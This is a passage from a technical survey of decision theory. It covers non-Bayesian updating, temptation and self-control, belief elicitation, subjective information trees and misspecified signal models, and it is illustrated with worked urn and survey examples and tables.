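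All this assumes that the evidence will be the same whatever the menu. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2020), in *Subjective Information Choice Processes*, let the agent choose what to learn. Suppose the agent with 40 balls of each colour can ask whether the ball is yellow or whether it is black, but not both. A menu with a bet on yellow and a sure 1/2 is worth 2/3, because the agent will ask about yellow. The same menu with a bet on black instead is also worth 2/3, because the agent will ask about black. But an equal mixture of the two menus, with half the stakes on each choice, is worth only 7/12, because the agent can ask only one of the questions. This violates the mixing axiom, and no single forecast can explain all three values.

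In their model, what the agent learns now can also change what it can learn later. A manager who studies one source of information may get better at reading it, and an investor who pays close attention today may be too tired to do so tomorrow. The ranking of long-run problems still identifies these limits, along with the agent's beliefs and tastes, but it cannot reveal information plans that are never more useful than others the agent has.

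### Agents that expect to update badly

An agent that foresees its own mistakes may prefer a smaller menu, which looks odd under the formula. *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein, 2006) models such agents by building on Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's theory of temptation and self-control. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a dieter might avoid a restaurant that serves cake, either because they would order it or because resisting it would spoil the meal. In Epstein's model, the temptation is a belief. Before the evidence arrives, the agent has a view of which posterior each signal would warrant. Once a signal arrives, a different posterior tempts it, and it acts on a compromise between the two.

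Epstein's model has three periods and one round of updating. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, extend it to any number of periods. Let p be the posterior the agent considers correct after a signal and q the one that tempts it. Write U(f) for the expected utility of f under p and V(f) for its expected utility under q. When the signal arrives, a menu M is worth

max over f in M of { U(f) + ((1 − α)/α) × [V(f) − max over g in M of V(g)] }.

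The term in square brackets is never positive. It measures how far f falls short of the most tempting act, and the agent pays this as a cost of self-control. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures its ability to resist. The act that solves the problem also maximizes αU(f) + (1 − α)V(f), so the agent chooses as though its posterior were

m = αp + (1 − α)q.

Suppose a good survey warrants a probability of 0.8 that demand is high, but the firm will feel tempted to treat the survey as proof, so q is 1. If α is 1/2, the firm will act on a posterior of 0.9. The table gives the value, after a good survey, of a ticket that pays if demand is high, a sure amount, and a menu with both.

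| Sure amount | Committed to the ticket | Committed to the sure amount | Both available | What the firm takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | The ticket |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | The sure amount |

The firm would be better off by 0.05 without the ticket in both rows, although it gives in only in the first. In the second row it resists, and removing the ticket would save it the effort. Under Strotz's consistent planning, by contrast, removing an option that the agent will not take changes nothing.

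Each menu with both acts has a value between those of the two commitments, or equal to one of them. This is the theory's central axiom, *set-betweenness*, which replaces the axiom that larger menus are never worse. An observer can also recover both posteriors from this pattern. The firm's ranking of commitments after a good survey gives the first, 0.8. The second is the posterior the firm expects to act on, and it is 0.9 because the menu is worth more than the ticket alone only when the sure amount exceeds 0.9. A further axiom in the 2008 paper requires such expectations to be correct, and one can test it because the model includes the agent's preferences in every period.

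### Underreaction, overreaction and the long run

The theory itself does not restrict q, so any bias needs an extra assumption. Under what Epstein and colleagues call *prior-bias*, the tempting belief is

q = (1 − λ) × (the Bayesian posterior) + λ × (the belief held before the signal).

If λ is 1, the agent feels tempted to ignore the news. With α at 1/2, a good survey then moves the firm from 0.5 to 0.65, half as far as it should. If λ is negative, the agent overshoots, and a λ of −2/3 gives the firm that moves to 0.9. Under *sample-bias*, past frequencies replace the earlier belief. Suppose a coin has landed heads in three tosses out of four and the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.5. An agent that gives the observed frequency a weight of 0.2 moves to 0.55, as though the streak would continue. With a weight of −0.2 it moves to 0.45, like a gambler who thinks tails is due. Epstein and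 colleagues leave it to future work to explain why an agent should have one bias and not the other, or when it might switch.

Willingness to pay for commitment can distinguish two firms that looked alike earlier. Both put the probability of high demand at 0.65 after a good survey, one because it underreacts and the other because it suspects that the survey company may just toss a coin. If each is offered a choice after a good survey between a ticket on high demand and a sure 0.7, both will take the 0.7. But the underreacting firm thinks in advance that the ticket would be worth 0.8 after a good survey, so it would pay up to 0.05 today to bind itself to choosing the ticket in that case. The suspicious firm would pay nothing. In this theory, an agent wants to commit if and only if it is not a Bayesian updater.

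*Non-Bayesian Learning* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2010) examines whether such biases disappear as evidence accumulates. The agent sees a long series of independent signals from a process with an unknown parameter, and after each signal it changes its beliefs by some multiple of the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and the agent believes the coin either has this bias or is fair. The table shows the factor by which its probability for the biased coin changes when it is nearly sure, wrongly, that the coin is fair.

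| Size of response | After heads | After tails | After three heads and one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Bayesian change | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| The Bayesian change | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 1.8 times the Bayesian change | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian agent's beliefs move back towards the truth, and the underreacting agent's do too, but more slowly. The overreacting agent's beliefs move so far away from the truth after each tail that a typical run of tosses leaves them further from it than before.

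The general result for an underreacting agent is that its forecasts almost surely become accurate if its prior gives the true parameter some probability and its response never shrinks to nothing. An overreacting agent's forecasts may also become accurate, but in some cases the agent has a positive probability of becoming certain of a false parameter. The paper originally included the claim that this probability could exceed one half, but a correction by the same authors withdrew it.

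The favorable result about underreaction requires that the size of the response not depend on the signal that has just arrived. An agent that takes tails at full weight but moves only a tenth as far as it should after heads will multiply its probability for the biased coin by about 0.58 over the same four tosses. This agent never overreacts, yet it can end up sure of the wrong answer. Underreaction can even be an advantage if none of the processes the agent considers is the true one. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that an agent that responds less and less to new data may then predict better than a Bayesian.

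### Is the self-aware agent coherent?

Epstein calls this agent rational in the sense that all its behaviour comes from one stable ranking of menus. Epstein and colleagues accept that the agent is dynamically inconsistent, since it would undo a commitment if it could, but they regard the theory as a coherent account of choice over time. The agent knows what it will do and takes that into account. It also satisfies consequentialism, because its choice after a signal depends only on the acts still available to it.

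The firm's forecast need not match its prior. Suppose it is tempted to overreact only to good surveys, so that it will act on 0.9 after a good result and 0.2 after a bad one. Its forecast averages 0.55, while its commitments reveal a prior of 0.5. Unlike the hopeful firm, it has consistent beliefs about the survey and demand, and the extra 0.05 is the average error it expects to make. This is the self-doubt Briggs describes, combined with a theory of choice.

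A bookmaker can still exploit the firm despite its self-knowledge. Like the overreacting firm, it will pay 0.01 today for an agreement to sell a ticket on high demand after a good survey, and then buy one at the same price. It accepts the first trade even though it foresees the second, contrary to what Levi and Maher's objection would suggest. If the price is 0.87, the firm expects to overpay by 0.07 after a good survey, so it takes the agreement as protection. It could avoid being exploited only by binding itself not to trade.

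Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the urn agent should change how it represents uncertainty instead of paying to avoid evidence. That objection has less force here, because the theory assumes that the pull towards q is like the smoker's craving, so the agent cannot reason it away. The evidence for this assumption would be a preference for commitment.

### Asking for the forecast directly

An experimenter could in principle recover a subject's forecast by watching them choose between many pairs of menus. Asking for it would be quicker, but the subject needs a reason to answer honestly. Chambers and Lambert (2021), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, show how to provide one for subjects who update by Bayes' rule. In their example, a person is about to take a pass-fail test and will have a better idea of the result after taking it. The usual method pays the subject by a *scoring rule*, a formula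 that makes an honest probability the most profitable report. Used before the test, this method reveals only the average of the forecast.

Chambers and Lambert start with a choice between two menus, offered to someone who is about to take a test. The first menu pays $6 for sure. The second lets the person decide, after the test, whether to receive $10 if they passed or $10 if they failed. Two people who both give themselves an even chance of passing may choose differently. Someone who expects to learn nothing from taking the test values the second menu at $5 and takes the $6, while someone who expects to know the result values it at $10 and chooses it.

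Their procedure combines a range of such choices. The subject reports a forecast, and the experimenter draws two numbers, A and B, at random between 0 and 1. She uses the report to calculate the expected value of a later choice between a sure B and a ticket that pays 1 for a pass. If A is at least as large as that value, the subject receives A. Otherwise the subject takes the test and then makes the choice. A false report never helps the subject, and for some values of A and B it leads the experimenter to pick the worse option. Honest reporting is therefore strictly best. If the reported cumulative probabilities are all within ε of the true ones, the expected loss is at most ε²/2.

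A simpler idea is to ask for the forecast first and the posterior later, and to score each separately, using the reported posterior as the outcome the forecast predicted. This works when one person predicts another's beliefs, but people predicting their own can adjust the second answer to make the first look better. A small lie about the posterior barely changes its own score, because that score peaks at the truth, but can noticeably improve the forecast's score. Karni (2020), in *A mechanism for the elicitation of second-order belief and subjective information structure*, proposes another procedure. Chambers and Lambert say that Karni's work on this problem uses a similar two-part structure, and they object that subjects would manipulate their later reports.

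Chambers and Lambert's procedure depends on the subject being Bayesian. Suppose self-control has no cost for the firm that will move to 0.9 or 0.1 when the survey warrants 0.8 or 0.2. If it reports 0.9 and 0.1, the experimenter will value its later choice at 0.45 + 0.5B for any B between those two numbers. The firm expects only 0.4 + 0.5B, because it knows that the tickets it buys after good surveys will win 80% of the time. It does better by reporting 0.8 and 0.2, the posteriors it thinks it should have.

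## 2020 and 2021: the information the agent has in mind

The dynamic argument against the Ellsberg choices assumes that the agent expects to learn whether the ball is yellow. In 2020, Hill objected that dynamic consistency concerns an agent's own plans, and an agent can plan only for news it thinks it might receive. If a theorist draws the decision tree, the test may compare the agent's early preferences with later preferences it never expected to have.

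### The tree the agent envisages

In Hill's example, an investor is considering a start-up that is running trials of its only drug. She has solid evidence that the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but she knows nothing about how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. Regular, good and bad correspond to black, red and yellow in the urn, and she makes both Ellsberg choices. After the trials, the company tells her only that the performance is not bad. The standard argument treats her earlier choice as a plan for exactly this news, but she might have expected the company to publish the full results, issue a partial report, or say nothing.

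Hill describes such an agent by its present set of priors, a finite list of *envisaged signals*, and the set of priors it expects to hold after each of them. The list of signals is the agent's *subjective tree*. The agent uses maxmin expected utility throughout, and Hill assumes no particular updating rule. Consequentialism holds automatically, because the agent's later ranking depends only on the priors it then holds. Dynamic consistency has two clauses:

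- If the agent expects to find g at least as good as f after every envisaged signal, it finds g at least as good now.
- If it also expects to find g strictly better after at least one of them, it finds g strictly better now.

The usual version imposes the same condition on every way of dividing the states into events, whether or not the agent expects to learn those events.

Suppose the investor thinks the company will either reveal whether its performance is bad or stay silent. She is choosing between a bet that pays if performance is regular or bad and one that pays if it is good or bad. She expects to prefer the first if she hears "not bad" and the second if she hears nothing. Because these later preferences disagree, consistency does not restrict her early choice.

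Hill proves that, for any list of two or more signals and any expected sets of priors, an agent can be consistent and still have more than one prior today. The proof constructs today's set of priors by combining, in every possible way, a set of probabilities for the signals with the priors expected after each signal. A rectangular set is constructed the same way, except that here the signals need not partition the states.

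In the urn example, suppose the agent thinks there is a probability r that someone will announce whether the ball is yellow. If nobody does, the agent will keep its original set of priors, and if somebody does, it will apply Bayes' rule to each of them. Under this construction, the agent values each bet at (1 − r) times its value under the original set plus r times its value under the rectangular hull.

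| Bet | No announcement expected | Announcement has probability 1/3 | Announcement certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.333 | 0.309 | 0.259 |
| Red | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Red or yellow | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Black or yellow | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The agent makes both Ellsberg choices as long as r is below 7/8, but the drawback of a rectangular set partly remains. With r at 1/3, the agent's probability for black ranges from about 0.31 to 0.37, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. Similarly, in Hill's numerical example, the probability of regular performance ranges from 5/18 to 17/36, although the evidence supports 1/3.

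### What the Ellsberg choices reveal

Hill's second result is about an agent that accepts the theorist's tree. The signals it envisages divide the states into events, and it expects to learn exactly one of these events. If such an agent is consistent, its present set of priors must be rectangular for that division. Epstein and Schneider had required the same of an agent with a fixed schedule, but Hill also uses the result to infer what an agent expects to learn. No set of priors that produces both Ellsberg choices is rectangular for an announcement about yellow, so a consistent agent that makes both choices must expect something other than that announcement alone.

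An economist has reason to recheck a model if the agent's set of priors is not rectangular, since the agent may have a different tree in mind. An analyst also has reason to use a rectangular set after agreeing with a client on what the client will learn.

A difficult case remains when an experimenter says at the start that she will reveal only whether the ball is yellow. If the agent believes her and still makes both Ellsberg choices, it is inconsistent by Hill's standard as well. Epstein and Schneider found the second choice intuitive even then. Under Hill's argument, critics must establish what the agent expected to learn, but once they have, the argument does not justify the agent's choices.

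### When evidence displaces other evidence

Siniscalchi's agent would pay up to 1/12 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Hill thinks this calculation wrongly uses the same priors to value both hearing the news and not hearing it. Agreeing to hear the news changes what the agent expects to learn, which can change its beliefs before any news arrives. Hill compares the decision to buying property insurance. The chance of damage may depend on whether the owner is insured, so the owner should value each option using the probability that goes with it.

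Hill proves that a consistent agent never does worse in any decision by accepting evidence if and only if the set of priors it would hold after accepting lies inside the set it would hold after refusing. If the agent already expected the evidence, the two sets are the same, so it is always willing to wait for it.

Suppose the urn agent expects to hear whether the ball is black, and someone offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow. If it would get both pieces of news, it would learn the exact colour. It can then keep its original set of priors, and the offer can only help. If the news about yellow would replace the news about black, its set might instead become the rectangular hull. Choosing between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 if it refuses the news and decides at once, but 7/12 if it accepts, so it refuses. Hill concludes that agents turn down "free" evidence only when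 accepting it means losing other evidence that they expected to receive.

This explanation is less convincing than it first appears, because the loss of 1/12 does not measure what the lost report about black was worth. In Hill's model, an agent that refuses the offer decides before the other evidence arrives, so the report could not have helped with this decision. An agent that could wait for the report would always pick the winning bet and get 1.

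The case is harder if the agent expected no news, because the offer doesn't replace any other information. For this agent to accept the offer in every decision, its new set of priors must be rectangular and lie inside the old one. Riedel and colleagues' calculation for the urn implies that only a single prior meets both requirements. The agent would therefore have to lose all its ambiguity when it agreed to hear about yellow, before hearing anything. If some ambiguity remains, it will refuse the news in some decisions.

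Hill could reply that the news is then not an improvement in information. But he counts one source as at least as good as another only if agents with the relevant beliefs would do at least as well with it in every decision, whatever their utility function. That definition makes it almost automatic that agents never refuse better information.

### Could a suitable tree excuse any choice?

An agent could defend almost any ranking of acts by saying that it might hear nothing and would then keep its present beliefs. If it expects to prefer one act to another after every signal, including silence, then it already prefers that act now, so it can never violate the first clause of Hill's condition.

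The second clause still constrains the agent's preferences. The original urn agent assigns the same value, 1/3, to a bet on black and to an option that pays 4/7 on black or red. It would still value them equally after silence or after "yellow". But after "not yellow", the option would be worth 4/7 and the bet only 4/9, so a consistent agent must prefer the option now. The agent in the table prefers it when r is 1/3, valuing the bet on black at 0.309 and the option at 1/3.

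Hill's fuller reply is that an observer can identify the envisaged signals from choices. He imagines a committee that draws up a shortlist for a building contract or a university post and picks the winner later. The agent similarly chooses which acts on a menu to keep for its final choice. It keeps any act that would be best under at least one of the sets of priors it expects to hold. Hill gives nine axioms that shortlists satisfy exactly when some collection of expected sets generates them, and proves that there is a unique smallest such collection.

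An observer could offer the agent a menu of two bets on the urn. The first pays 1 on red or yellow, and the second pays 1 on black and 1.05 on yellow. The second is better after "yellow", and also after "not yellow", when the agent values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7. After silence the first is better, worth 0.67 to the agent against about 0.60 for the second. If the agent keeps the first bet on its shortlist, it must therefore consider silence or some other news possible. An agent that drops the first bet, but would choose it if it had to decide now, is inconsistent on its own tree.

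The method does not assume that present and later preferences fit together, which is necessary for testing whether they do. By contrast, Dillenberger and colleagues' formula for valuing menus makes the prior equal the average posterior. But a shortlist shows only which beliefs the agent thinks possible, not how likely it thinks they are. An agent that thinks silence has a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps the same bets as one that is almost sure of it. An agent also loses nothing by keeping an option, so a cautious agent might keep them all. Hill presents the method as a conceptual foundation and leaves practical measurement to later research.

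Noor and Yang face a similar difficulty because they also rely on the agent's private beliefs about its evidence. But their test, which varies how rare a signal is, seems easier to run.

### The half that makes evidence valuable

Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, returns to agents that know which events they might learn. He splits dynamic consistency into two conditions. Suppose f and g give the same results outside an event E. The first condition is that if the agent finds f at least as good as g before learning E, it still does afterward, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. The second is the converse, that if the agent finds f at least as good as g after learning E, it already did before.

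Galanis proves that the second half is equivalent to evidence never having negative value, assuming that the agent likes mixtures and that having chosen an act never makes that act less attractive. The proof in one direction is short. If the second half fails, the agent will take f after learning E although it strictly preferred g in advance. Without the evidence, it would choose g from a menu of the two, so the evidence leaves it with the act it considered worse in advance.

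In the other direction, let f be the plan the agent will follow with finer information, and g its plan with coarser information. We can turn g into f by replacing g's results with f's on one event at a time. The agent will approve each replacement when it learns that event, so by the second half it approves each one now. Therefore f must be at least as good as g.

Knowing the probability of each announcement does not remove the problem. In one of Galanis's examples, a maxmin agent has two extreme priors over four states. One gives the states probabilities of 40%, 10%, 25% and 25%, while the other gives them 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Both give the first two states a total probability of one half. The agent values the act (1, 2, −2, 3) at 0.85 and the act (1, 2, 1, −1) at 0.6. If it learns that one of the last two states is true, it values both acts at 0, so it may choose the one it originally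 valued less.

Galanis then weakens the requirement. Evidence is *weakly valuable* if the agent prefers some mixture of deciding with it and deciding without it to certainly deciding without it. Evidence is not even weakly valuable to the urn agent that applies Bayes' rule to every prior. When yellow pays 1, this agent plans to bet on red, but it will bet on black if it hears "not yellow". Moving a fraction α of the stake from red to black lowers the value of its bet from 2/3 to 2/3 − α/12, so no mixture helps.

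Some agents do meet the weaker requirement in this problem. One example is a smooth agent with φ(z) = −e^(−z) that gives the 30-ball prior a weight of 0.51 and the 50-ball prior a weight of 0.49. If it applies Bayes' rule to the weights, it also prefers red in advance and black after "not yellow". But it slightly prefers putting a quarter of its stake on black to putting all of it on red.

The first half of dynamic consistency also has a weaker version, which concerns beliefs that an observer can infer from trade. Following work by Luca Rigotti and co-authors, Galanis considers the prices at which an agent holding f would not want to trade tickets on each state. Normalized to add to one, these prices act as probabilities. Galanis proves that they follow Bayes' rule if and only if an agent who considers f at least as good as every mixture of f and g before learning E considers f at least as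 good as g afterward.

Applying Bayes' rule to every prior does not guarantee this. If the urn agent holds the bet on red or yellow, it will refuse to trade at prices equal to any of its priors, because the bet is worth 2/3 under all of them. One of these priors has 50 red balls. After the agent learns "not yellow", that prior implies prices of 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red, and at those prices the agent would now sell red and buy black.

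Galanis offers other updating rules that do meet the condition. For the urn agent, one of them amounts to ranking acts after the news by their worst-case gain over the act it chose earlier. If b is its posterior for black, switching from red to black gains 2b − 1, which is −1/9 at worst, and switching from black to red gains −1/7 at worst. The agent therefore keeps whichever plan it chose. It needs to remember only that choice, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, which must keep using maxmin, also has to remember its alternatives. The drawback is inertia. If the agent had somehow chosen black when yellow pays 1, it would stay with black even though it had thought red better in advance, so evidence can still have negative value for it.

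### Coarse and incomplete lists of events

Hill's agent may expect unusual signals, but it understands what each one would mean. In Minardi and Savochkin's *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating* (2016), the agent may divide the world more coarsely than the analyst does. In their example, an investor is considering buying shares in a firm that will pay a dividend of $4 if demand is strong and the firm expands, $2 if demand is strong and it does not, and $1 if demand is weak. Low profits at mid-year mean either weak demand or an expansion. The investor will pay for an option that is worth something only if the dividend is $4. Yet after a low-profit report, she will pay at most $1 for a share.

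No prior over the three states fits these choices under Bayes' rule, but they make sense if she thinks only in terms of strong and weak demand and takes low profits to rule out strong demand. Minardi and Savochkin call this an *exclusion error*, since she drops a state that the news allows. In an *inclusion error*, she keeps a state that the news rules out.

Their version of dynamic consistency compares only acts that give the same results in every state the agent itself treats as ruled out. With their other axioms, this implies that the agent groups the states into contingencies, values an act by adding up one term for each contingency, and after any news drops the terms for contingencies it considers inconsistent with that news. An observer can recover the contingencies uniquely from the agent's rankings before and after each event. The coarse grouping might reflect unawareness or a wish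 to save effort.

An agent can meet this standard and still have a forecast that disagrees with its prior. In another of their examples, the agent gives hypothesis B a probability of 0.6 and treats mixed evidence as compatible with B but not with the rival hypothesis, A. The first column below comes from the agent's own probabilities for the evidence.

| Evidence | Probability | Bayesian posterior for B | Agent's posterior for B |
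|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.32 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Favours B | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1 |

The agent's average posterior is 0.87. A bookmaker could win the difference of 0.27 for certain by using the same bets as with the hopeful firm. If the agent hears only that the evidence does not favour A, it gives B a probability of 0.75, although it would be certain of B after either of the two remaining results. The weaker form of consistency preserves the agent's plans only for bets that fit the agent's own categories.

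Other agents know that their list of events is incomplete. *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov, 2009) shows how choices over time can reveal this. One act pays $10 in period 2 if a first coin lands heads, and $10 in period 3 if it lands tails. Another also pays $10 in total whatever happens, but the timing depends on later tosses. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral and does not discount the future. If it foresees every event, both acts are worth $10 to it under any prior. So if it values the second act at only $9, it has failed to see that the payments offset one another, and ambiguity cannot explain the lower value.

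After the first toss, the agent may understand the rest and value the second act at $10, whichever way the coin landed. This breaks ordinary dynamic consistency, and a bookmaker could buy the act for $9.50 and sell it back for $9.90. Kochov therefore requires consistency only for acts that depend on events the agent already foresees. Under this axiom and two others, the agent foresees more as time passes, and its beliefs about foreseen events come from updating a single rectangular set that covers all events. Conversely, Kochov proves that if an agent satisfies full dynamic consistency and consequentialism, and its tastes do not depend on the state, it must value all such offsetting payments correctly.

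Kochov's agent plans for later choices using its present understanding, so its forecast leaves out the insight that will change its mind. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) shows that an agent that knows it is missing something may refuse to commit to future choices, even when it can make them depend on how uncertain events turn out. Uncertainty alone cannot explain this refusal, since an agent that could list every possibility could write a plan that covered them all.

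## 2016 to 2026: agents with a wrong model of their evidence

Kochov's and Piermont's agents leave some events out of their plans. An agent with one prior and a full list of events can still be wrong about how often each signal arrives. Its plans will be dynamically consistent as long as it keeps applying Bayes' rule to the same wrong signal model, but its updating will look biased to an outsider who knows the true model. Since 2016, economists have worked out when a wrong model could explain such behaviour, which depends heavily on what the outsider can observe.

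### Posteriors without a forecast

Suppose an observer knows an agent's prior and the posterior it adopts after each signal, but not how likely it thinks each signal is. In 2016, Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv showed that Bayes' rule could have produced these posteriors under some signal model exactly when the prior is a weighted average of them with a positive weight on each, which means it lies in the relative interior of their convex hull. The weights then serve as the agent's probabilities for the signals. Bohren and Hauser extended the result to more general signals, including continuous ones, and found that many of the biased updating rules in the literature satisfy the condition.

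A rule for partisan bias is consistent with Bayesian updating on a wrong model of the evidence in some cases but not in others. The agent increases the correct posterior for the state it favours by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. If the firm with the 80% survey favours high demand and uses a power of 1/2, its posterior for high demand is about 0.89 after a good result and 0.45 after a bad one. To count as a Bayesian, the firm must expect these posteriors to average to its prior of 0.5. It must therefore underestimate the chance of a good result, giving it a probability of about 0.12 when half of all results are good. With a power of 1/4, the posteriors are about 0.95 and 0.67. Both are above the prior, so no model with only these two results fits.

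The condition is harder to meet when there are more states than signals. Suleymanov's agent first gives each colour in the urn a probability of 1/3. After "not yellow" it gives black 4/9 and red 5/9, and after "yellow" it is certain of yellow. No weighted average of these two posteriors equals the prior, because averaging keeps black and red in the ratio 4 to 5, while the prior gives them equal probability.

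### Adding the forecast

Bohren and Hauser's main theorem assumes that the observer also knows the agent's forecast. A forecast and an updating rule can come from the same signal model if and only if the forecast is plausible and there are *no unexpected beliefs*, meaning that the posteriors the agent expects are the ones its rule can produce. The model is then unique, except for how it divides probability among signals that lead to the same posterior.

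The proof is short when there are finitely many signals, each with its own posterior. Let r(s) be the forecast probability of the posterior xₛ that follows signal s. For a Bayesian, the joint probability of the signal s and the state ω is r(s) × xₛ(ω). Dividing by the prior probability of the state gives the signal model:

π(s | ω) = r(s) × xₛ(ω) / p(ω).

For each state, these numbers add to one across the signals, because plausibility makes the average of xₛ(ω) equal p(ω). Applying Bayes' rule to them gives back the posterior xₛ, and the formula has no free parameters for the observer to choose.

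If the firm's prior is 0.5 and its posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2, plausibility also determines the forecast, since only equal weights average to 0.5. The formula then gives a good result a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 when demand is high. But if the survey can also come back mixed and leave the firm at 0.5, plausibility no longer determines the forecast, since weights of q, 1 − 2q and q are plausible for every q between 0 and 1/2.

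| Result | Posterior | If demand is high (q = 0.1) | If demand is low (q = 0.1) | If demand is high (q = 0.4) | If demand is low (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Firms with these two models react identically to every result, but they disagree about whether the survey is worth buying. For the bet that pays 1 if demand is high and −1 if it is low, the survey is worth 0.6q in advance, which is 0.06 to one firm and 0.24 to the other.

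Two earlier firms have no such model. One will move to 0.9 after a good survey and 0.2 after a bad one, and expects each result half the time, so its forecast averages 0.55. The other expects to move to 0.8 or 0.2 but actually moves to 0.65 or 0.35. Its forecast is plausible and fits a survey that is right 80% of the time, but its updating fits one that is right 65% of the time, and no single model fits both.

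### Separating two kinds of error

Bohren and Hauser call an error in the forecast *prospective bias* and an error in the updating rule *retrospective bias*. They describe three special cases, each with, in a specific sense, only one kind of error.

A *sophisticated* agent updates wrongly but correctly predicts how often it will hold each posterior. A single model can represent such an agent only if its posteriors actually average to its prior. A firm that thinks the 80% survey is right 65% of the time meets this condition, since it moves to 0.65 and 0.35 equally often, but the partisan firm does not, since its posteriors average 0.67. "Sophisticated" has a stronger meaning in Epstein's theory, where the agent knows that it will misjudge the evidence and will pay to restrict its later choices. Bohren and Hauser's sophisticated agent thinks its posteriors are right. *The Behavioral Foundations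 of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, calls the corresponding models *introspection-proof*, because even unlimited data would show the agent nothing inconsistent with its model.

A *naive* agent forecasts as a correct Bayesian would, then misreads the signal. This requires a rich set of signals, because the wrong posteriors must also be among those a correct Bayesian might reach. A *retrospectively correct* agent reads every signal correctly and is wrong only about how often each posterior will arise. For example, a firm is retrospectively correct if it believes q is 0.4 for the survey with three possible results when q is really 0.1.

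Their search application shows why the distinction matters. A firm can adopt one of two technologies, and each is equally likely to pay 1 (high value) or 0 (low value). Examining a technology costs 0.1 and produces a normally distributed signal with variance 1. The signal's mean is 1 if the value is high and −1 if it is low. After examining one technology, the firm decides whether to examine the other. It knows the means but is wrong about the variance.

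Suppose the firm thinks the variance is 2. After a signal z, its log odds of high value are z when they should be 2z, so it underreacts. After a signal of 1, it gives high value a probability of 0.73 when it should give 0.88. It also expects the second signal to be less informative than it will be. These two errors affect the decision to keep searching in different ways. Pairing the wrong updating rule with the correct forecast, or the correct rule with the wrong forecast, separates their effects. For example, a naive firm that believes the means are 2 and −2 and the variance is 4 has the same wrong updating rule but the correct forecast. The table gives the cutoff for the first signal below which the firm examines the second technology.

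| What the firm gets wrong | Believed variance of 2 | Believed variance of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Only the updating rule | 0.63 | 1.89 |
| Only the forecast | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Both | 0.26 | −0.47 |

When the firm believes the variance is 2, underreaction makes a good first signal look less convincing than it is, which encourages the firm to search, while the poor forecast discourages search. The errors largely cancel, so correcting only one would make the firm's search decisions worse. When the firm believes the variance is 6, it expects so little from a second signal that it will settle for a technology with a 46% chance of high value. The first signals that leave it near this threshold are bad ones, and underreaction makes them look better than they are, so the firm searches even less than the poor forecast alone would imply.

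The forecast can also affect the contract a lender offers. In the 2023 version, an overconfident entrepreneur decides whether to pay an opening fee for a line of credit, then sees a signal about future returns and decides how much to borrow. If overconfident entrepreneurs are naive, they value the credit line in advance the same as unbiased ones do, so a lender cannot use the fee to separate the two groups. The lender does best by charging a higher interest rate and a lower fee when biased borrowers are more common or more biased. Other forecasts lead to very different contracts.

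Bohren and Hauser also study confirmation bias, in which an agent sometimes misreads signals that contradict its current view. If the bias is severe enough, an agent learning alone may become certain of the wrong state, whatever its forecast. But the forecast matters when agents learn from one another's actions, because each must judge what signals the others probably had. In one example, agents who expect uninformative signals to be rare can settle on the wrong state, while agents who expect them half the time may never settle.

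### Where time inconsistency enters

For a single signal, all these agents are dynamically consistent, because their forecast and their updating come from the same model. With several signals, the model that fits an agent's updating may change as its beliefs change.

Suppose the firm always moves halfway from its current belief to the correct posterior, and the survey is right 80% of the time. At a prior of 0.5, the firm updates as though the survey were right 65% of the time. If it expects to treat a second, independent survey as 65% accurate too, it expects to reach 0.775 after two good results. But after the first good result moves it to 0.65, the halfway rule moves it only to 0.766 after the second. Its second update fits a model in which a good result has a probability of 0.695 if demand is high and 0.395 if demand is low. If someone will offer it a ticket on high demand for 0.77 after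 the second survey, it plans to buy after two good results but then refuses.

If the firm foresaw the change, it could keep its plans by believing that the second survey works differently depending on the result of the first. Bohren and Hauser also identify updating rules that fit the same model at every prior. One such rule multiplies the change in log odds by a constant, as the searching firm does. Confirmation bias generally doesn't fit the same model at every prior, because the agent's reading of a signal depends on which state it already favours.

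### Signals that never occur

Shmaya and Yariv assume that the agent is right about which signals are possible, as do Bohren and Hauser. Molavi (2021) drops this assumption in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*. An observer sees the prior of a large group of identical agents and the full distribution of their posteriors. In one example, the prior for the high state is 0.5, a quarter of the agents move to 0.8, and the rest move to 1. No weighted average of 0.8 and 1 is 0.5, but these agents could all be Bayesians who thought they might see a different signal that would have lowered their belief in the high state.

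The firm in an earlier example started at 0.5 and moved to 0.8 after a good survey and to 0.6 after a bad one. No model with only two results can explain this, but the same idea can explain it if the firm thought the company might abandon the survey, and would do so only if demand was low.

| Result | Firm's probability if demand is high | Firm's probability if demand is low | Posterior for high demand | Actual frequency |
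|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 3/7 | 2/7 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |

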